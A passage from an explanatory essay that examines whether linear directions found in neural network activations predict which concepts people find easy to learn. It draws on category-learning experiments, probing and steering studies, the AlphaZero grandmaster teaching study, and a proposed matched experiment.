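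The circle also illustrates Cover's count. Seven points in a plane have 44 separable labellings out of 128. For points on a circle, these are the labellings in which each category forms an unbroken run, plus the two that put every day in the same category. A straight line in the plane can separate the weekend from the other five days, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. A probe with access to the whole layer could probably separate those three days too, because seven points in a space with that many dimensions can usually be divided in any way.

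It is less clear whether the gaps between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the test with clock times in Llama 3.1 8B. The shifts were real but never more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

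Sentences that were uncertain about the day did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed near the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days, and moved inwards as the sentence became less certain. In excerpts from the web, the activations also formed seven clusters once Gupta and colleagues had removed the effect of the preceding text. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. On this view, each day has its own direction, although the seven directions share a plane. Days of the week are a discrete concept, so a continuous one such as colour may behave differently.

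### Whether the network uses what a probe reads

A probe shows that a layer contains information, but not that later layers use it. The small shifts around the circle with time of day may be an example, because they were readable but the model did not appear to use them to predict the time of an event. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activations around the circle, halfway towards a neighbouring day, the predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size in a direction outside the circle, along which early and late times differed, changed it by one to two hours.

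Steering is a more direct test of whether a model uses a direction, but it has limits. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can drift between layers or languages, and that pushing further along a direction may stop increasing the effect. A large push can also produce activations that no real input would, so a change in the output does not prove that the model normally uses that direction.

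Still, there is good evidence that many concepts have useful directions. Lee and colleagues list studies that found them for sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, describes evidence that concepts related to trustworthiness become LS early in a language model's training. But even similar concepts do not always have directions. A 2025 study found that a linear function could turn a model's representation of a country into that of its capital, but could not turn a company's into that of its chief executive. The difference seemed to depend on how often the two names occurred together in the training data.

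The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all concepts have directions, is therefore false if a direction must be one-dimensional. The weak version, that some concepts have them, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of those concepts. Lee and colleagues propose replacing both with narrower claims that specify the model, layer, concept and set of examples, and whether the network uses the information or only contains it.

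## Does the finding make linear directions a poor guide?

Researchers who look for linear directions usually hope to find concepts that people can understand. As Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out, some versions of the hypothesis build this hope in by describing the directions as matching human-interpretable concepts. The research on category learning suggests an argument that the hope is misplaced:

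1. When experimenters match similarity, people learn non-linearly separable (NLS) categories as easily as linearly separable (LS) ones.
2. Separability is therefore not what makes a category easy.
3. A linear direction shows only that a concept is linearly separable in activation space.
4. Activation space can stand in for the space in which people perceive the examples.
5. A linear direction therefore gives no reason to expect that people will find the concept easy.

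"Easy" here means what it meant in the laboratory, that people learn to sort examples correctly with few errors.

### How well the premises hold

The evidence that people learn linearly separable and nonlinearly separable (NLS) categories equally easily is good for small sets of simple shapes and fairly good for striped disks. For the simple shapes, Levering and colleagues even found an NLS advantage. The evidence is weaker for other materials. *Straight talk about linear separability* reports signs of a linear constraint in larger, better separated categories, and Conaway and Kurtz found that people learned a diagonal boundary better than two matched alternatives. So the premise is true of some materials and not others. The argument can still hold, because an advantage that depends on the materials is little help in predicting which of a network's concepts will be easy to learn.

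If people find separable and non-separable categories equally easy to learn, we can conclude that separability is not what makes a category easy only if the experimenters matched everything else that matters, and they may not have. The results do rule out a large advantage that holds for all materials, so separability is a minor influence at best.

A linear probe alone shows only that a direction separates examples of a concept from other examples. But if the projection onto that direction rises steadily with the 
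degree of the concept, it also measures how well each example fits.

### Can activation space stand in for perception?

The experiments measured separability in the features of shapes, faces and disks. Applying their results to a network's activations requires assuming that the two spaces have much the same geometry, which is the weakest premise in the argument.

There is some evidence that linear directions track human judgments. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. For each of 32 scales, they built a direction in two Llama models by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". They projected the 360 words onto each direction. The projections correlated with people's average ratings on every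 scale, from just above 0.3 on the weakest to more than 0.8 on the strongest. Scales whose ratings were correlated in the survey also tended to have similar directions.

A correlation of 0.8 accounts for 64% of the variation in ratings, but one of 0.3 accounts for only 9%. Kozlowski and Boutyline built their directions from words for contrasts that people already make, so the result is weak evidence about directions that a probe or a sparse autoencoder might find. Rating a familiar word is also a different task from learning a new category.

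Even if the distances matched perfectly, linear separability would not account for the large effect that rotation has on human learning. Rotating activation space doesn't change which concepts are linearly separable, because a weighted sum can point in any direction. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), nothing singles out the axes of individual units in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. Students who learned Rosedahl and Ashby's diagonal bands of striped disks finished at 77% correct for the short bands and 68% for the long ones. When the same bands were turned by 45 degrees, so that one feature was enough to tell the categories apart, other students averaged 94% for both lengths. The rotation did not change the distances between disks on the experimenters' graph, so no one could have predicted which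 version would be easy from those distances and the fact that a straight line divided the categories.

But the argument's conclusion does not depend on this premise. If the two spaces match, the findings about people carry over, and separability adds little to what similarity already predicts. If the spaces differ, we cannot infer anything about one from linearity in the other alone. They differ for the Othello network, whose activations made it easy to read who owned a disc but hard to read whether the disc was black or white, which a person can see at a glance.

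What survives is narrow. Linearity on its own is no reason to expect ease, but linearity may come along with something else that is.

### Necessary, sufficient and predictive

People who call linear directions a poor guide could mean any of three things:

- **Linearity is not necessary for ease:** some easy concepts have no linear direction.
- **Linearity is not sufficient for ease:** some concepts with a linear direction are hard.
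- **Linearity does not predict ease:** concepts with a linear direction are no more likely to be easy than concepts without one.

One clear example is enough to establish either of the claims about necessity and sufficiency. The claim about prediction is about rates, so establishing it requires a comparison across many concepts.

Experiments with shapes and striped disks suggest that linear separability is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to learn categories. Many of Levering and colleagues' students mastered categories that were not linearly separable. Ell and Ashby (2006), whose data Rosedahl and Ashby reanalysed, taught people three pairs of striped-disk categories that differed only in how far apart they were. The best boundary was a straight line for every pair, yet final error rates were 1%, 21% and 47%, the last close to guessing. Some of these errors were unavoidable because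 the closer pairs overlapped. The diagonal bands are a clearer example because they did not overlap.

Whether linear separability predicts difficulty is harder to settle, and the answer depends on which categories are compared. Rosedahl and Ashby did not test this across their 17 structures, but in a rough check using their figures, error rates averaged 20% for the ten structures with a linear best boundary and 15% for the seven without. Someone who used linearity to predict difficulty would have done slightly worse than someone who ignored it. However, the studies differed in materials and amount of training, so the five-point gap means little.

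The 70 ways to divide the eight shapes of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins give the opposite result. Based on the error rates that Nosofsky and colleagues reported for each type, the average error rate is 4.1% for the 14 LS divisions and 6.7% for the 56 NLS ones. Separability therefore predicts easier learning here, but almost all of the advantage comes from the six divisions defined by a single feature.

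### What matching removes

Matched experiments hold similarity constant and test whether linear separability makes a difference, using categories in which the two do not go together. The results could therefore make separability look useless as a guide, even if it predicts ease of learning in categories where the two do go together. Similarly, a barometer predicts rain without causing it, but would look useless to someone who compared only days with the same air pressure.

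Linear separability and good clustering usually go together. One measure of clustering is the average number of features that items share within a category, counting each item's match with itself, minus the average number they share across categories. For the 70 divisions of the eight shapes, it is 1 for Type I and 0.75 for Type IV, the two LS types. It is 0.5 for Type III, 0.25 for Type V, and zero for Types II and VI. Every LS division is better clustered than every NLS one, so an experimenter using all eight shapes can't match the two kinds on clustering. Medin and Schwanenflugel's matched pair uses only six.

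The psychologist Egon Brunswik objected to this kind of design in general. According to *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004), he argued that experimenters who combine variables freely "untie" things that vary together in nature, and may even create combinations that never occur there. He wanted psychologists to draw their materials at random from the environment they meant to generalise to, and to use statistics afterwards to separate the variables. In one 1944 study, an experimenter followed a student around for four weeks and asked her at random moments to judge the size of whatever she was looking at.

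The matched experiments show whether linear separability itself makes a category easier to learn, but not whether linear directions are a useful guide to which of a network's concepts to explain to someone. If concepts with directions also tend to be well clustered, or to depend on a single feature that people notice, choosing them could work well even if linearity itself doesn't help.

It is uncertain how much of this link exists in activation space. Almost any labelling is linearly separable in a large enough layer, so separability alone is weak evidence of clustering. Accuracy on new examples is better evidence, and a wide gap between the two groups is better still, provided the groups also look different to people. To test the link, a researcher could follow Brunswik and sample directions at random from a network, then count the errors people make in learning each one. Hand-picked directions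 would not be a fair test, because researchers tend to pick the ones they already understand.

### A direction for an arbitrary exclusive-or

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* gives an example of a concept that is linear but probably hard to learn. Its experiments used statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", half of which began with the name Alice and half with Bob. A linear probe on the activations of the language model LLaMA 2 could almost perfectly pick out the statements that began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both.

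People can learn XOR categories, and anyone told to look for the name and the word "not" would probably learn this one. Without that hint, a learner would also have to consider the city, the country and whether the statement was true, and neither the name nor "not" is informative on its own. The probe result is therefore not a good reason to call the category easy. However, the expectation that people would find it difficult comes from experiments with simpler materials, not from tests with these sentences.

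If the expectation is right, a category can be linear in activation space without being easy to learn. This is weaker evidence against a guide that also considers how prominent a direction is. The name and the negation were among the three directions along which LLaMA 2's activations varied most, whereas their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. One reader of the post, using another model and other text, got above 90% accuracy on two basic features but at most 75% on their XOR, a score that a simple "or" can achieve.

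A small network shows why an XOR can be readable but only weakly represented. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained the network to compute "and" for every pair of its inputs, and found that a different weighted sum of the same units can give any other logical combination. With Newgas's illustrative activations, reading an XOR takes weights more than twice as large overall as reading one input does. Larger weights also amplify noise from the network's other computations. Ranking directions by strength would therefore place many arbitrary XORs lower.

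### Days arranged in a circle

The days of the week pose the reverse problem. People handle them easily, but language models arrange them in a circle, which takes two dimensions. A single direction pointing towards Wednesday, for example, would rank Wednesday first, then Tuesday and Thursday together, then Monday and Friday, and finally Saturday and Sunday. Someone who saw the days in that order might guess that the direction meant "middle of the week", but couldn't recover the sequence of days from it.

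So a concept can be easy without lying along one dimension. The days are still linearly separable, because a straight line in the plane of the circle can separate any one day from the other six. They therefore don't show that an easy concept can do without linear separability. Gupta and colleagues give another reason to treat the days as separate concepts. When they moved an early layer's activations around the circle in equal steps, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. The colour of an Othello disc is a better counterexample to the claim that easy concepts must be linearly separable.

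The human side also needs care, because adults know the days of the week by heart after years of use. They would plausibly learn an unfamiliar seven-step cycle quickly from labelled examples, but this is an expectation rather than a finding.

### What can be said for directions

Linear directions are attractive mainly because a researcher can easily use one to read a concept or steer a model. But only the last step is simple. Many nonlinear layers may come before it, and a person looking at the input has to do the work of those layers unaided.

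Chiaburu and colleagues' results for image networks show that directions can reconstruct a network's activations well and still be hard to understand. They trained sparse autoencoders in 27 combinations of method, network and image collection, and all of the autoencoders captured at least 89% of the variation in the activations. To estimate how understandable the directions were, the researchers had a language model guess each direction's concept from captions of images that strongly activated it, then use the guess to predict activations on other images. Predicted and true activations correlated at between 0.02 and 0.43 on average. Poor captions could explain some of the low scores, and a language model is only a substitute for a person, although its scores correlated with people's in a small survey. But neither good reconstruction nor sparsity reliably indicated a high score.

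A direction also provides a graded scale, which may help with teaching. A researcher can sort examples by their projections onto it and show people those at the two ends, where the contrast should be clearest. Based on Kozlowski and Boutyline's correlations, people would probably agree with the order for many familiar contrasts.

The ends of a scale can mislead, though. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) argues that understanding a neuron requires looking at everything it does, not just its highest activations, and uses the example of a neuron that adds up evidence for "dog" and for "pet". Its top images would be pet dogs, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that it detects dogs and then be surprised when it responds to a cat. The ends of a direction can mislead in the same way, particularly since directions overlap. When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed a word towards "beautiful",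 the model also tended to rate it higher on scales with similar directions. Three dimensions accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the words' projections on all 32 scales. A person who saw only the most beautiful and the ugliest words might therefore learn "good" and "bad" instead.

Training gives the best reason to expect a link between directions and human concepts. An image classifier learns labels that people chose, and it usually ends by computing one weighted sum per label and choosing the highest. To classify well, it has to make the labelled categories close to linearly separable in its last layer. Chiaburu and colleagues also mention newer autoencoders that learn from concepts people have annotated. In such systems, a clear direction could be evidence that people use the concept.

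That evidence covers only the concepts with labels, not the thousands of other directions that an autoencoder may find in the same layer. For labeled concepts, the label is already a more direct sign that people have the concept. A labeled concept can still be hard to learn. A network trained on bird species may separate two warbler species with a single weighted sum, while a beginner with the same photographs keeps mixing them up.

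## Experiments in which people learn or judge concepts taken from networks

Several experiments have tested people on concepts taken from networks, or on images described by network features. In some, people learned a concept and researchers counted their mistakes. In others, people saw what activates part of a network and tried to predict its response. An experiment cannot show whether having a linear direction makes a concept easier to learn or judge if every concept in it has one.

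### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero's activations

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays better than any person, so its activations may contain chess ideas that people do not have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

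AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the search selects one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explained the choice, and that the concept had a direction v in one of the network's layers. Let z⁺ₜ be the layer's activations t moves into the selected line, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in a rejected line. The direction then had to satisfy

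v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

with the inequality reversed for plans that avoid something. Of the vectors that met this condition, the method chose the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute value, which sets most entries to zero. Taken literally, a vector made entirely of zeros would qualify, so a working version needs some minimum difference between the two sides.

These concepts are linear in a looser sense than linear separability requires. A position is an example of the concept if the inequality holds at every step, so it has to meet several linear conditions at once. The positions that meet them all form a convex region, like the "large and red" corner of a graph of size and colour, but a single weighted sum and threshold may not separate that region from the rest.

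Schut and colleagues then filtered the concepts for teachability. For each one, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the stronger version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. In the cases they plot, it learned faster from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts, but at least some of them seem to have been removed because earlier versions already chose the stronger version's moves too often, not because the concepts were unteachable.

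A second filter kept a concept only if it could be reconstructed better from the main activation patterns in AlphaZero's own games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's moves and continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

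| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. In AlphaZero's plan, the bishop first goes to a more aggressive square, provoking a pawn move, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn move weakens the defences around Black's king, which allows White to sacrifice the queen later. This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying AlphaZero's play, and two of four new ones afterwards.

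Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If the scores changed by whole numbers of puzzles, an ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts would be at least 0.32, and the p-value for the gain would be at least about 0.02. A test that counts only rises and falls gives a p-value of 0.11.

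The larger problem is that the study had no control group. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The tests on earlier versions of AlphaZero included a comparison with random positions, but the tests on grandmasters did not. The scoring may also have missed some learning. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments but chose a different one.

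The experiment is tentative evidence that carefully selected directions can supply useful teaching examples for exceptionally skilled people. It offers little evidence about linearity, because Schut and colleagues looked only for concepts with linear directions.

### Learning categories of photographs

People can learn a category of photographs quickly even if they never see the same photograph twice. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) asked people to give each of 120 pictured objects to one of two dinosaurs with different tastes. Each group had to sort the objects by one dimension (how metallic, food-related or animal-related they were), with the boundary at its median. In a second task, people chose between two pictures on each of 60 trials, and a picture's reward increased linearly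 with the same kind of dimension. After excluding people who scored below 50%, Demircan and colleagues analyzed data from 91 people in the first task and 82 in the second. In both tasks, people did better than chance within a few trials.

Demircan and colleagues then tested whether network features could predict people's choices. For each of 86 networks, they trained a linear model on the features of the pictures a person had already seen and used it to predict that person's next choice. All but one of the networks did better than chance. The best were mostly versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. In the category task, 16 networks predicted people's choices better than the dimensions that defined the correct answers, and 14 of those were CLIP models. CLIP also made some of the same mistakes as people.

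This is good evidence that a linear rule on network features can imitate how people learn some categories. But the categories themselves came from people, since the three dimensions belong to a set of 49 that other researchers had built from human similarity judgments. Each rule also used a threshold on one dimension, which produces the kind of linearly separable category people find easiest. Demircan and colleagues left nonlinear rules for future research, and they did not compare their linear models with an exemplar model, which might have predicted the same choices.

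Demircan and colleagues' results also suggest that tight clustering is not enough to make a network resemble people. Networks that separated types of object more clearly tended to predict people's choices better, but the correlation was only 0.29. Among networks of the same design trained on the same images, those trained with captions predicted choices better than those trained to recognise altered copies of an image, even though the latter separated the types of object more clearly.

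A comparison with monkeys also suggests that language matters. *How monkeys carve up the visual world* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by Han Zhang, Gouki Okazawa and colleagues in which three monkeys completed more than ten image-sorting tasks over about 315,000 trials. The monkeys learned common distinctions, such as animate and inanimate, within two or three days and applied them to new images. They could also tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones and physically large objects from small ones. But they failed to generalise the distinction between Eastern and Western cultural objects, which people handled well. The monkeys behaved most like networks trained on images alone, while people behaved most like networks trained to match images with language.

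One control in Zhang and colleagues' study bears on linear separability, although the study was not designed to vary it. When images or types of object were assigned to two groups at random, the monkeys learned slowly and generalised poorly. Cover's count implies that a large enough layer can linearly separate even random groups, provided there are not too many images. The monkeys' difficulty therefore fits the view that separability in a large space does not make a category easy to learn. But the images in a random group also share no common resemblance, so the control cannot distinguish the effect of linearity from that of similarity.

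### Do prototypes work better in network features?

Researchers have also used network features to revive the debate between prototype and exemplar models. Laboratory studies had mostly favoured exemplar models, but the studies used simple stimuli. Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgments from 2,571 people, who sorted 10,000 small photographs into ten familiar categories such as cat, ship and truck. People agreed with the official label 95% of the time on average, but only 9% of the time for the most misleading photograph. The models had to predict how people's answers for each photograph would be divided among the categories, including their mistakes.

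Battleday and colleagues took features from two networks trained to recognise the same ten categories. They compared exemplar models with prototype models, some with straight boundaries and some that could have curved ones. In the 2019 preprint, they reported that simple prototype models outperformed exemplar models on these features. In the published version, *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020), they concluded more cautiously that flexible models combined with rich image features fit people's decisions best, and that simple prototype models can perform comparably to exemplar models.

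Such features make it easier for a prototype model to do well, because training had already made the ten categories almost linearly separable. The better network's final linear classifier sorted 93% of the photographs correctly. When categories form distinct clusters, the nearest prototype and the nearest remembered examples usually belong to the same category, so prototype and exemplar theories become hard to tell apart. Features from a network trained without labels did not predict people's decisions well, which suggests that training with labels was largely responsible for the other features' success.

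The participants also already knew the categories, so the experiment measured how people apply familiar names to blurry pictures, not how easily they learn new concepts. It varied the shape of the boundary in the models but did not include categories that were nonlinear in the network's features.

### Predicting what activates a unit

Another way to measure whether people understand part of a network is to ask them what will activate it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 units from nine image networks this way. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very weakly, then judged which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the researchers' quality checks.

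People were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse with synthetic images generated to activate the unit strongly. The photographs in these trials were the most extreme in the collection. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme images, starting with the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. Activations tapered off smoothly, so as far as the researchers could tell, the less extreme images were not a separate group that activated the units for a different reason.

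People can therefore recognise the ends of a unit's scale without understanding the scale as a whole. The same may be true of other directions in activation space, since a unit is a direction along one axis. Every concept in this experiment was linear in that sense, yet some were much easier to recognise than others. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but units in the more accurate networks were no easier to understand. A more accurate classifier makes its labelled categories closer to linearly separable in its last layer, so this is some evidence that making the labelled categories more separable does not make individual units easier to understand. The evidence is indirect because the units came from many layers.

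Directions that combine several units may be easier to understand than single units. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites an earlier paper, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), in which such combinations were more interpretable on average. Directions from a sparse autoencoder scored higher than single units on the 2023 paper's own index of interpretability, and directions found by clustering similar activations scored higher still. All of these directions are linear, so linearity can't explain the differences. The success of clustering suggests that similarity may be part of the explanation.

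A clearer case comes from word vectors, lists of numbers that describe how words are used. *From superposition to sparse codes* describes a 2012 experiment by Murphy and colleagues that compared two ways of finding dimensions in such vectors. One, singular value decomposition, finds the dimensions along which the vectors vary most. The other requires each word to have a positive value on a few dimensions and zero on the rest. The two methods predicted people's behaviour and brain activity about equally well. But in a test of whether people could make sense of the dimensions, precision was 46% for the first method and 92% for the second. Both methods describe a word as a weighted sum of dimensions, so linearity cannot explain why the second method's dimensions were so much easier to interpret.

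There is less evidence about people for recent sparse autoencoders. Chiaburu and colleagues relied mainly on a language model's scores, but they mention a method by Bianchi and colleagues whose descriptions of directions agree with ones that people wrote. This agreement suggests that the descriptions are sensible, but it does not show that people could use them to sort new images correctly.

None of these experiments compares people's understanding of learned directions with their understanding of random ones. Schut and colleagues say that examples based on a random vector would not help an earlier version of AlphaZero improve, but the comparison they report used random positions and did not involve people. The images at the ends of a random direction can still be striking, so people might do better than chance on one. Without testing people on random directions, we cannot tell how much of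 their success with learned directions is due to those directions having been learned.

### An experiment that would vary linearity

None of these studies compares linear and nonlinear network concepts while matching them on how similar their examples look to people. Such an experiment could use, as its linear concepts, directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in one layer of an image network. The nonlinear concepts should also come from the network. If the experimenter invented them, people might find them hard only because they were arbitrary.

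The experimenter could look in later layers for concepts that are not linear in the chosen layer, because a direction in a later layer is usually a nonlinear function of the activations in an earlier one. Suitable directions would be those that a small nonlinear network can predict from the chosen layer with, say, 95% accuracy on new images, but that a linear probe can predict with at most 75% accuracy, the best a straight line can do on exclusive-or. Since both kinds of concept are linear somewhere in the network, the experiment would test whether linearity in the chosen layer matters.

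The next step is to match the images in psychological space. Before learning begins, a separate group of people would pick the odd one out of three images at a time, and the experimenter would build a similarity map from their choices. Network features could help narrow the set of candidate images. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, found that such features predict human similarity judgments surprisingly well and can help predict how hard new image categories are to learn. But the features didn't capture some of the structure in people's judgments, so the final matching should rely on the judgments themselves.

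For each linear concept, a computer would search for a nonlinear concept and choose images so that the two had the same full pattern of distances within and between categories, not just the same average distances. Exemplar models should then predict the same number of errors for both concepts, whatever the models' parameter settings. The two concepts should also be matched on how well a single, easily named feature sorts the images.

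Experiments also need to control whether a flat boundary separates the categories on the map of human similarity judgments. If the linear concepts were separable there and the nonlinear ones were not, any advantage for the linear concepts could be due to separability in the network or on the human map. The best design would include all four combinations: separable for the network only, for people only, for both and for neither.

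Participants would learn each concept from feedback, with a new image on every trial so that they could not memorise the answers. They would then sort more new images without feedback, including both moderate and extreme examples. The main measure would be the number of errors. Random directions would serve as a baseline for how well people can learn any direction, and random groups of images as a baseline for how they do when there is nothing to learn. Some participants would train on one concept and take the test for another, to check for the kind of general improvement that may have helped the grandmasters.

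The experiment would need many concepts as well as many people, because a result based on two or three pairs of concepts might depend on their subject matter. With 40 pairs and 20 learners per concept, it would require 1,600 training sessions, or 400 participants if each learned four concepts. That is far fewer people than Battleday and colleagues recruited. A two-group comparison would need roughly 90 people per group to reliably detect a difference as large as the one Levering and colleagues found with simple shapes, so this experiment should detect a difference of that size unless concepts vary enormously in difficulty.

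To test whether linearity is a useful guide in practice, the experimenter would also need a second, unmatched set of linear and nonlinear concepts, drawn at random from the network. The two sets could give different answers:

| Matched pairs | Random sample | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear concepts easier | Linear concepts easier | Linearity, or something the matching missed, helps people learn, and directions are a useful guide |
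| No meaningful difference | Linear concepts easier | Directions are a useful guide because they tend to have other features that help |
| No meaningful difference | No meaningful difference | Directions are a poor guide |
| Nonlinear concepts easier | Linear concepts easier | Linearity itself does not help, but directions are still a useful guide |

If an advantage in the matched pairs appeared only for concepts separable on the human map, it would support a linear constraint on human learning but not the use of activation space to find easy concepts. The experimenter should also decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, for example those under three percentage points in accuracy, and collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Otherwise a small experiment could appear to support the sceptics just because it failed to find an effect.

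Matching might be difficult. If a network's linear concepts are usually much better clustered than its nonlinear ones, most concepts will have no suitable partner, and the pairs that remain will be unusual. The number of unmatched concepts would itself show how closely linearity and similarity are related in the network.
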